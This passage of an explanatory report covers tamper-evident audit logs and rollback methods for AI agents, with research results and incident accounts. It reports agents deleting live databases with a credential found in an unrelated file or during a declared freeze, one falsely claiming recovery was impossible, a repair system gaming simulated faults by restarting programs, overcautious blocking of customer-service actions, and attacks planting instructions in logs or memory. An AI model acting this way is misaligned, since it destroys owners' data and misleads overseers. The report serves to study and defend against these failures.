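Both tricks fail if somebody outside the company has a copy of the latest hash, known as an anchor. Suppose the shop sends c08a to an outside auditor just after the approval. The auditor can later check that the log contains an entry with that hash. A log that stops at entry 2 doesn't contain one, and neither does a rewritten chain, because its third hash is different. An intruder can still rewrite any entries added after the anchor.

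Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those to the final entry. But this test assumed that the forger left the later hashes unchanged. When they instead recorded a second, consistent history from some point onwards, the chain alone revealed none of the ten forgeries, while anchors revealed all of them.

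### What tamper-evidence costs

A company can send an outsider a single hash for a whole batch of entries by combining them in a Merkle tree. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the company supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the verifier recalculates the root. For 10,000 entries this takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same size for a recording system called PunkGo.

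Bindschaedler and colleagues send their roots to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Larger batches cost less but leave more of the recent events unprotected.

| Events per anchor | Time unprotected, at one event per second | Fees per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 |

The fees are projections for a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. On Ethereum itself, they would be 3,000 times as high.

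Most companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. Two companies that work together can agree on a timestamping service. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

Recording an event with the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the program was preparing an anchor, which it could do in the background. Zhang's PunkGo, which also checks whether the agent has permission for each action, took a median of under 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. An agent's test run can take minutes, so neither delay would matter much.

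### Incomplete and false records

Tamper-evidence therefore adds little overhead, but it guarantees only that the log hasn't changed since it was written. If an agent runs a command outside the recorder, the command is never logged and the chain shows no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise that the log is complete.

Remote attestation could make it harder to bypass the recorder. Special hardware identifies the software it is running and signs the result, so an outsider can confirm that the agent's commands go through an unmodified version of the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and note that a stolen hardware key or an unmonitored route would still defeat it.

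PunkGo puts a single trusted program between agents and the things they act on. Zhang argues that a computer's owner has a right to a complete record of what agents do on it. But anyone with full administrator access can stop the program and rebuild the log, and on a personal computer that usually includes the owner. So the log may satisfy the owner, but without an outside anchor it is weak evidence for anyone else.

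An entry can also be false from the start. If an agent reports that it ran the tests when it did not, the chain preserves the false report, so the test server should write that entry itself. An intruder who controls the server can still invent new entries, and then only entries from before the last anchor remain trustworthy.

An audit trail can be accurate in every entry and still not reveal a fault. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) analyses systems that consistently follow a rule nobody has declared. For example, a company's policy may state that a rule remains the same rule if it is reworded without changing its content, while the company's software treats every edit as a new rule. The log and the provenance graph both record each edit correctly, so people can find the fault only by comparing the policy with how the software treats pairs of records.

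### The reasons an agent gives

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends logging agents' reasoning, including the plans they rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because the text differs between providers and versions and may reveal private or proprietary information, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to store it.

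The text is also output from the model, so it may not describe what caused the decision. The printing agent might write that it chose a setting for its low distortion score when it would have chosen the first option on any list, much as Agent Laboratory did with its datasets. If the log contains the full prompt and the model is still available, an investigator can test this by changing only the distortion score and rerunning the decision several times. If the agent keeps choosing the same setting, the score was probably not the reason.

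Reasoning can still give investigators a useful lead. For instance, anyone who read Fable 5's transcript in Epoch AI's experiment would have known to count its repeated runs. That is a good reason to keep the reasoning where contracts allow it, provided investigators check it against the recorded actions.

### When nobody reads the log

The shop's log was complete on the day of the change, but nobody looked at it until after the suppliers were paid. Agents also produce far more log entries than people can read. An agent that logs one event per second produces 86,400 entries a day, which would take an engineer 120 hours to read at five seconds each.

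The usual solution is to have software read the log. Fixed rules can flag known problems, such as a merge without human approval, and a model can answer more open-ended questions. Souza and colleagues' system accepts questions in ordinary language. The audit agents that examined DiscoveryAgent's report found far more altered claims when they had the full record.

An audit trail helps when somebody already has a question, but constant monitoring is harder because harmful events are rare. Suppose an agent logs 86,400 events a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 9 of those but also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events. It raises about 95 alerts a day, 86 of them false. One engineer could check them all, but a company with a hundred such agents would get 9,500 alerts a day. A log can also contain text the agent took from websites or emails, and an attacker could plant instructions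 there to mislead a model that reads the log.

### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough for an investigation is also worth stealing. The shop's log could include customers' names, suppliers' bank details and any passwords in files the agent opened.

Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore keep sensitive content out of the chain, which holds only hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool used. The recorder can encrypt the content of each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events gets three keys and can't read the rest. But the system derives these keys from one key per batch, so if a court ordered the company to hand over that key, whoever received it could read every event in the batch.

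European data protection law can require a company to erase personal data, but removing an entry breaks the chain. The company can instead destroy the entry's encryption key, which makes the content unreadable but leaves the hash in place. It also has to replace or destroy the batch key, which can be used to recreate the entry's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this method satisfies the law.

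The hash chain takes about 51 megabytes for 100,000 events, while full prompts, files and test output take much more. If a company deletes that content early to save space, the remaining hashes can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recover the content from the hashes.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow monitoring of the system once it is in use. Article 12 lists detailed minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced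 a match and the people who verified the result.

According to the Act's text as published by the Future of Life Institute, providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so companies have no official technical standard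 for their logs yet.

Article 12 covers what a high-risk system does in use. It doesn't apply to a coding agent that repairs a shop's sales report, and it doesn't require a bank to record which agent wrote its credit-scoring software.

The Singapore Consensus covers agents directly but isn't binding. Its companion report on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles, which means authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during the work and afterwards. Developers should build the logging and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping their audit trails consistent.

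The Consensus calls for tamper-evidence, but Article 12 does not mention it. A company could meet the wording of Article 12 with a log that its own administrators can edit.

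## How rollback works

Once an investigator has traced a fault to an agent's action, someone has to undo that action. An agent changes both its context and the outside world as it works. Its context is the text the model works from, including its instructions, its earlier steps and the results of its commands. The outside world includes files, databases, bank accounts and other people's inboxes.

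Software can rewind an agent's context by deleting everything after a certain point, but this doesn't undo the agent's changes to files. Traces of the deleted text can also survive on the server that runs the model, which keeps intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed the agent's decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the deleted text. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

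### Four kinds of action

Effects on the outside world are harder to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: harmless to repeat, exactly reversible, possible to compensate for with a further action, and irreversible.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to pay a new supplier's first invoice. The agent reads the invoice, adds the supplier's bank details to a settings file, marks the invoice as paid in the database, pays £200 and emails a confirmation. An hour later, somebody notices that the agent paid and emailed a different firm with almost the same name.

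| Action | Class | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Harmless to repeat | Nothing to undo | Nothing |
| Edit the settings file | Exactly reversible | Restore the previous version | Nothing |
| Mark the invoice as paid | Exactly reversible | Mark it as unpaid | Reports that counted it as paid |
| Pay £200 | Compensable | Ask the firm to return the money | Delay, fees or a refusal |
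| Send the email | Irreversible | Send a correction | Whatever the firm learned from it |

The first class contains only actions that change nothing. Setting a price to £10 is also harmless to repeat, but it replaces the old price, so the shop may still need to undo it.

Whether an action is compensable or irreversible can depend on the circumstances. Zhai and colleagues treat an email as compensable, because the sender can correct it, and a settled payment as irreversible. But a correction is enough only if the email contained something like a wrong delivery date, not if it revealed a customer's address. Similarly, when the shop overpaid its regular suppliers, it could deduct the excess from their next payment. It can't do this with the firm it paid by mistake, because it has no further payments to make to that firm, so it depends on the firm to return the money.

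A better model can't make a payment easier to undo once it has gone out, but the shop could make rollback easier by using different tools, such as a bank service that allows cancellations, or by changing the order of the steps. If the agent had waited for somebody to check the firm's name before sending the payment and the email, the shop would have had to restore only the file and the database.

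An agent doesn't always need to start over. Zhai and colleagues propose returning to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants. They tested this in 1,008 runs with simulated tools, where users changed their requests partway through. The results were about as good as those from starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. But the rule assumes that exactly reversible steps never cause the conflict. In the shop's case, it would return the agent to just before the payment, and the wrong bank details would still be in the file unless the agent noticed them.

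### Reverts, snapshots and transactions

Engineers have several ways to undo a change, and each covers a different part of the outside world.

Version control software such as Git stores every saved version of a project's files. A revert adds a new version that undoes an earlier change but keeps later ones. If someone has since edited the same lines, an engineer may have to combine the versions by hand. A revert does not change data that the faulty code has already written elsewhere.

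A snapshot is a copy of a whole set of files at one moment, and some tools also save the memory of running programs. Restoring a snapshot discards every later change, right or wrong. If the shop restored an hour-old snapshot of its database, the false "paid" mark would disappear, but so would every order customers placed in that hour.

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose the agent has to mark an invoice as paid and reduce the amount the shop owes. If the second change fails, the database aborts the transaction and undoes the first. If both succeed, the transaction commits, which makes the changes permanent. In most databases, other users don't see the changes until then. The bank's systems are outside the shop's database, so aborting the transaction can't recall a payment the bank has already received.

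A company can also limit how much it may have to undo by releasing a change to a few users first. Suppose a shop serves 10,000 customers a day, and its new checkout page fails for one customer in 50. A full release would prevent about 200 customers from paying on the first day, while a release to 1%, or 100 customers, would affect about two. But there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 would hit the fault, and the shop might then release the page to everyone. With a release to 5%, that chance falls below 1 in 10,000, but about ten customers would be unable to pay.

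### Sagas

Some jobs involve several companies and take days, so no single database can hold them open as one transaction. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into steps that each take effect immediately. Every step T has a matching compensating action C. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the first three in reverse order:

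T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁.

The rollback order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If T₁ opens an account for a supplier and T₂ files an invoice under it, the software has to remove the invoice before it can close the account.

Unlike a transaction, a saga lets other people see and act on unfinished work. A manager could read a report that includes an invoice that the software later removes. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if a hotel refuses a late cancellation.

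*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of agents. In its main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip to Berlin and Cologne. The software records each booking, its cancellation terms and the bookings that depend on it. If one booking fails, the software cancels the earlier ones and asks the agents to replan the affected part of the trip. Separate agents check the plans, because models tend to forget constraints during long tasks. When a delayed flight upset the plans for a family dinner, Claude 3.7 sent the host to the airport and left the oven unattended. Chang and Geng tested the system on planning problems like this one, so their results are stronger evidence about replanning than about how reliably agents can cancel real bookings.

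### Undoing a failed repair

There is better evidence that rollback helps agents that repair computer systems. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that fix failures in cloud services without human help. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair. If the repair makes things worse, a fourth agent undoes it.

STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

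severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinite severity. Before each repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands, and no other agent may change anything in the meantime. If severity is higher at the end than at the start, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

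The severity score may rise during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, severity goes from 12 to 18 while an agent moves work off a machine, then falls to 9, so the repair stands. In another, an agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so the undo agent restores the earlier state.

Rollback in STRATUS works only if the undo agent can reverse every command. The system therefore rejects irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup instead.

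Chen, Pan and colleagues tested the system on 13 simulated failures, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid the effects of the failed attempt. The sample is small and the model is old, and a stronger model might get more repairs right the first time. STRATUS repaired half of a second set of 18 failures, but in eight cases it exploited the fact that restarting a program removed the simulated fault. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than live services.

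The severity score also covers only what the company measures. The shop's double payment broke no service and raised no alert, so STRATUS would not have rolled it back.

### Rewinding the agent and its files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice when it gets stuck on a long task. The software saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. Before going back, the agent writes a short note about what went wrong, and the software adds this note to the restored context.

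In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that could only continue from there tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't match the originals. Another agent started over 26 times. Each restart restored the files but undid the library repairs, and the agent never completed the task. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

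Zhuang and colleagues built a set of 82 engineering tasks and tested the system on them with GPT-5.4. They also tested the system with one part removed at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent no longer has a record of its changes but still has to work with their effects. Without the note, it may make the same mistake again.

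The gain was this large partly because the chosen tasks often involve operations that the agent's ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests, the agent learned from an automatic checker that its work had failed, whereas an agent at the shop might never find out. The system also can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a payment.

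### Holding back what nobody can undo

It is safer to delay payments and emails until the rest of the job has succeeded. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a software layer that sits between an agent and its tools and delays actions in this way.

A developer first labels what each tool does. When an agent books a trip, Atomix reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it can cancel them later. When the agent tries to send a confirmation email, Atomix holds it and tells the agent the email is queued. If the whole job succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations. Atomix also waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish, so two agents don't overwrite each other's changes.

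Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 jobs that should have ended without an email, for reasons such as a failed tool or outdated information, and counted how many emails were sent anyway.

| Method | Unwanted emails out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

A saga does badly with emails because it acts first and compensates later, and a sent email can't be unsent. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other established methods also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

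Atomix had a smaller advantage in recovering from ordinary faults. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving errors behind. Agents that restored a checkpoint completed 16, and agents using each of six other methods completed at most two.

The result with the wrong label shows how much rollback depends on the developer's description of the tools. Delaying actions also can't help when a job includes two irreversible ones. If Atomix releases a payment and the email then keeps failing, the job is stuck halfway, and the software can only report this to a person. While an action is in the queue, the agent also can't use its result, such as the bank's confirmation number for a payment.

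*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also delays outside actions, but checks the whole job before releasing anything. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary in a chat channel. Each step looks routine, but together they could reveal the key. Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a separate copy, queues its messages, and records which results each message came from. In 45 risky jobs, it stopped every harmful action before it took effect, while existing kinds of safeguard stopped 14. Undoing the file changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds. The researchers designed the 45 jobs around the kind of risk Cordon targets, so other tests may show a smaller difference.

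### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can cause a new error if the agent has already acted on the outside world. Suppose the shop's agent is paying the right supplier this time.

1. The agent asks the bank to pay £200, and its request carries the identifier A. The bank pays.
2. The agent's software crashes before it saves the bank's reply.
3. An engineer restores a checkpoint from just before the payment.
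4. The agent finds no payment in its context, so it writes a new request with the identifier B. The bank pays again.

Banks and other services often guard against repeats by storing the identifiers of requests they have already processed. If a payment request arrives twice with the same identifier, the bank returns its first reply without paying again. This works well for ordinary software, which resends exactly the same request. But a model writes the request again, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and the new version may have a different identifier or wording. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents, and found that none ensures each outside action happens exactly once.

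One remedy is to have the software around the agent create the identifier. The identifier should name the job, for example "invoice 318, first payment", so that it stays the same after a restore. An identifier based on the agent's exact wording would change if the agent wrote "Inv. 318" the second time. One based only on the supplier and the amount would make next month's genuine £200 payment look like a repeat.

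The software needs a record of the actions it has released. It should write an entry before it sends a request and add the reply when it arrives. It has to store this record outside the checkpoint, or a restore would erase it. After a restore, the software looks up each request's identifier in the record before sending the request.

| What the record contains | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
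| No entry | The request never went out | Send it |
| An entry with a reply | The payment went through | Give the agent the saved reply |
| An entry without a reply | Nobody knows | Ask the bank about A, or resend the request as A |

The last case is difficult because some services, usually including email, can't look up an earlier request or recognise a repeat. Cordon resends such a request only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for someone to review. This prevents the supplier from receiving the same email twice, although it may not receive the email at all.

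AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by reusing the logged results of earlier steps instead of running them again. But the restored context doesn't include payments the agent made after the checkpoint, so the agent could repeat a payment unless its note mentions it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, points out that a restore can also bring back a permission that somebody has since withdrawn. Only 27 of the works included any way to roll back.

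### What triggers a rollback

A rollback can follow a failed check, a worsening measurement or a person's decision. Atomix cancels a job when a tool fails or when information that the agent relied on has changed. STRATUS rolls back changes when its severity score worsens. People can also start a rollback because of a problem that no program measures, as the shop's engineer did after the suppliers received too much money.

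Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix its cause. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 31% of them, an agent or a program had flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next step but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the error. The researchers judged that returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The researchers used an AI model to make these judgements and no person checked them, but they fit the finding that AgentRewind did much worse without its note about the failed attempt.

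False triggers also do harm. If the shop checks its error rate every hour, and normal variation sets off a false alarm in 1% of checks, it has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm a day. Waiting for two bad readings in a row would make false alarms much rarer but leave a real fault in place for another hour.

An overcautious rule can also stop an agent from doing its job. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested software that blocks an action if it can't find a good enough way to reverse it. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service task, average scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, a weak model's score rose from 0.29 to 0.47, probably because many of its actions were mistakes. On retail tasks, a stronger model's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the blocking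 prevented.

How sure the shop should be before it rolls back depends on what the rollback would cost. Suppose an alarm goes off after a new release, and p is the probability that the release is to blame. If rolling back costs R and leaving a faulty release in place costs L, rolling back is worthwhile when

p × L > R, or p > R/L.

If a faulty release would cost the shop £1,000 and a revert costs £50 of an engineer's time, the shop should revert even with only a 6% chance that the release is at fault. If the only option is to restore a database snapshot and lose £800 of orders, the shop should be more than 80% sure that the release is at fault before restoring it.

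## What rollback cannot repair

The rule for deciding when to roll back assumes that the rollback will work. It can fail in four ways.

| What goes wrong | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| The backup is lost too | An agent deletes the order database and the snapshots stored with it |
| The effect has left the system | The suppliers already have the money |
| Someone finds the error late | Every snapshot the shop still has contains the error |
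| Other work depends on the error | The shop has based next year's budget on the faulty report |

### Backups that disappear with the data

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by a company called Railway.

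The founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task on a test system when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses. The agent deleted the volume with one request, which took nine seconds.

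The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April confirming this. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main events but not on the backups or the keys.

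| Question | Crane, before the recovery | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent delete the volume? | With a key it found in a file | The same |
| What could the key do? | Anything, because Railway offered no limited keys | Anything in the account, but limited keys existed and the choice wasn't obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | The request deleted them | They only looked unavailable |
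| How much data was lost? | Three months | None |

Only Crane's side could know what task the agent had and what it did before the request reached Railway. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

The clearest missing safeguard was a delay on deletions requested by a program. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program's request took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Crane also wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, because the agent's written rules didn't stop it.

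Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes a similar loss two months earlier, when Claude Code wiped the systems behind an online course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and all the automatic snapshots. Grigorev had approved the command, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Amazon, which hosted the platform, had kept a hidden copy and restored the database in about 24 hours. Grigorev now also keeps backups where the command that deletes the database can't reach them.

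Both owners recovered their data because the hosting company had a copy that neither owner knew about. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a less fortunate case, in which an agent followed links out of a test folder, deleted live files, and damaged the Git history beyond recovery.

Suppose the shop has a 1% chance of losing its database in a given year, and the same chance of losing its backup. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both in one year is 1 in 10,000. If whatever destroys the database also destroys the backup, the chance of losing both is still 1 in 100.

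### A rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that a rollback would not work. LatestLY (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts from that day, which report this answer and later that the rollback had worked. The details of the freeze and the conversation come from Lemkin. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable.

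The missing safeguard was a barrier between the development and production databases. After the incident, Replit began separating them automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Such a mode would enforce a freeze, whereas Lemkin's freeze was apparently only an instruction. Masad also said users could restore a backup with one click, according to NDTV (2025). But a user who believes an agent's claim that recovery is impossible may never try, so it is safer to check recovery options with the hosting company than with the agent that caused the damage.

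### A lost television season

In October 2026, an AI agent got the blame for a deletion it probably didn't cause. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had let an agent into its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) points out that the report relied on unnamed sources. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, initially confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about an AI agent.

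TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the edit by mistake, with no AI involved, and that a backup had failed. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, quotes TV4's programme director as saying the raw material survives. TV4 has an interest in how people see the incident, but a named executive's account of an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources.

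Nobody disputes the loss. Editors have to cut the whole season again, so the series, which was due to start on 22 November, will now appear in 2027. Aftonbladet put the lost work at hundreds of days. The missing safeguard was a working backup, and the usual way to test one is to restore from it before an emergency.

### After the restore

Restoring a database doesn't restore the systems around it. When PocketOS went back to its three-month-old copy, its newer customers disappeared from the database, but Stripe, the service that collects their payments, kept billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

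Recovering the missing data would solve most of this, but the recovered copy would lack any booking that a rental firm entered after the first restore, so somebody would have to merge it with the current data. Recovery also could not help the people who had already waited at a desk that Saturday.

Restoring a snapshot can be pointless if an error is discovered late. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders a day and keeps daily snapshots for 30 days. A faulty program records the wrong tax on 20 orders a day, and somebody notices after 45 days. All 30 snapshots contain the error. Even if the shop had a snapshot from before the error, restoring it would erase 45,000 orders to remove 900 wrong ones.

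The shop would do better to keep the database and correct the 900 orders. To find them, it needs a record of which program version wrote each order, so a good audit trail can still help when every useful snapshot has expired.

### How an error spreads through later work

Suppose an agent labels 10,000 of the shop's emails as either complaints or non-complaints, and wrongly marks every email containing the word "refund" as a complaint. Before anyone notices, other agents use the dataset to run two experiments and train a model. The arrows show what each item feeds into.

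```
dataset -> experiment 1  -> paper
dataset -> experiment 2  -> paper
dataset -> trained model -> sorted emails
```

Correcting the dataset changes nothing to the right of the first arrow. Someone has to follow each path and decide what to do.

| Item | How it used the dataset | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Compared two models using the labels | Rerun it |
| Experiment 2 | Measured the length of the emails | Keep it, because it never used the labels |
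| Paper | Reported both experiments | Correct or retract it, depending on the rerun |
| Trained model | Learned from the labels | Test it on correct labels, and retrain it if it has learned the error |
| Sorted emails | The model sorted them | Sort them again |

The provenance record determines how much the shop has to withdraw. If it shows only that both experiments opened the file, the shop has to suspect both. If it also shows which columns they read, the shop can clear experiment 2. If there is no record, the shop may not know that the paper exists.

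The longer a path is, the more likely it is to have a missing link. If the shop has a 90% chance of having recorded each link, it can follow a three-link path to the end only 73% of the time (0.9³).

The trained model is the hardest to repair because it doesn't keep what it learned from each example separate. Each example adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the next adjustment starts from the result. For example, a hypothetical model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees. Its three examples should all be 4, but the first is wrongly recorded as 8.

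| | Start | After example 1 | After example 2 | After example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the error | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Without the error | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

The wrong example initially pushed the parameter 2 too high. But subtracting 2 at the end would give 2 instead of the correct 3.5, because the later examples have already corrected most of the error. The right adjustment is easy to work out for one parameter, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate it exactly for a model with billions of parameters that affect one another.

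The dependable remedy is to train again on corrected data. If the developer saved checkpoints before the bad data came in, training can restart from the last of them. Otherwise it has to start from the beginning. Other models may have been trained on the faulty model's output, and those need the same examination.

Agents with lasting memory face a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Always-On Agents* describes how a false note planted in one session can influence an agent much later. By then the agent may have written summaries based on the note, so deleting the note alone doesn't remove its influence. The survey therefore counts a memory as recoverable only if everything the agent derived from it, and the decisions it affected, can also be rolled back. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that the works it covers focus more on storing and retrieving memories than on recovering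 from bad ones. These findings describe published research, not how many products can recover, and the survey doesn't claim to include every relevant work.

### Retracting a research claim

A journal retracts a paper by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. The paper usually stays online with a warning. Retraction is therefore closer to a compensating action than to a restored snapshot, and it works only if people see the notice.

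Retraction has traditionally been slow. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction for 2,047 retracted biomedical papers. The average was 50 months for papers published by 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Some of that improvement is an illusion, because a paper published in 2010 that would take five years to retract had not yet been retracted at the time of the study.

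Retraction doesn't stop citations. *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined about 13,000 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only about 5% mentioned the retraction. Some citing authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, but readers of the rest would still have no warning.

Few AI-produced papers have been retracted so far, and the known retractions were quick. Three mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 contained a sign error and were withdrawn by early December. In 2024, a Frontiers journal retracted a paper by human authors within days because its AI-generated pictures of a rat were absurd. Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist v2, withdrew a paper that had passed review at a 2025 workshop, but it had agreed in advance to do so.

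Anyone could see that the rat was wrong, and a mathematician can find a sign error by working through the page. A fabricated experimental result can't be caught in either of these ways, so these cases don't show how long one would go undetected.

### How long AI-written code survives

If faults in AI-written code are often found late, people should change that code sooner than human-written code. Reverts fell slightly at the company that doubled its output, which is some evidence against this, but reverting is only one way to correct code. Researchers therefore also measure survival, which is how long a line stays unmodified after it merges.

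Studies disagree on whether code written by agents lasts as long as code written by humans. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines survived longer than those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in survival, but more bug fixes to agents' code. Kraishan found that people changed some agents' code less often than human code.

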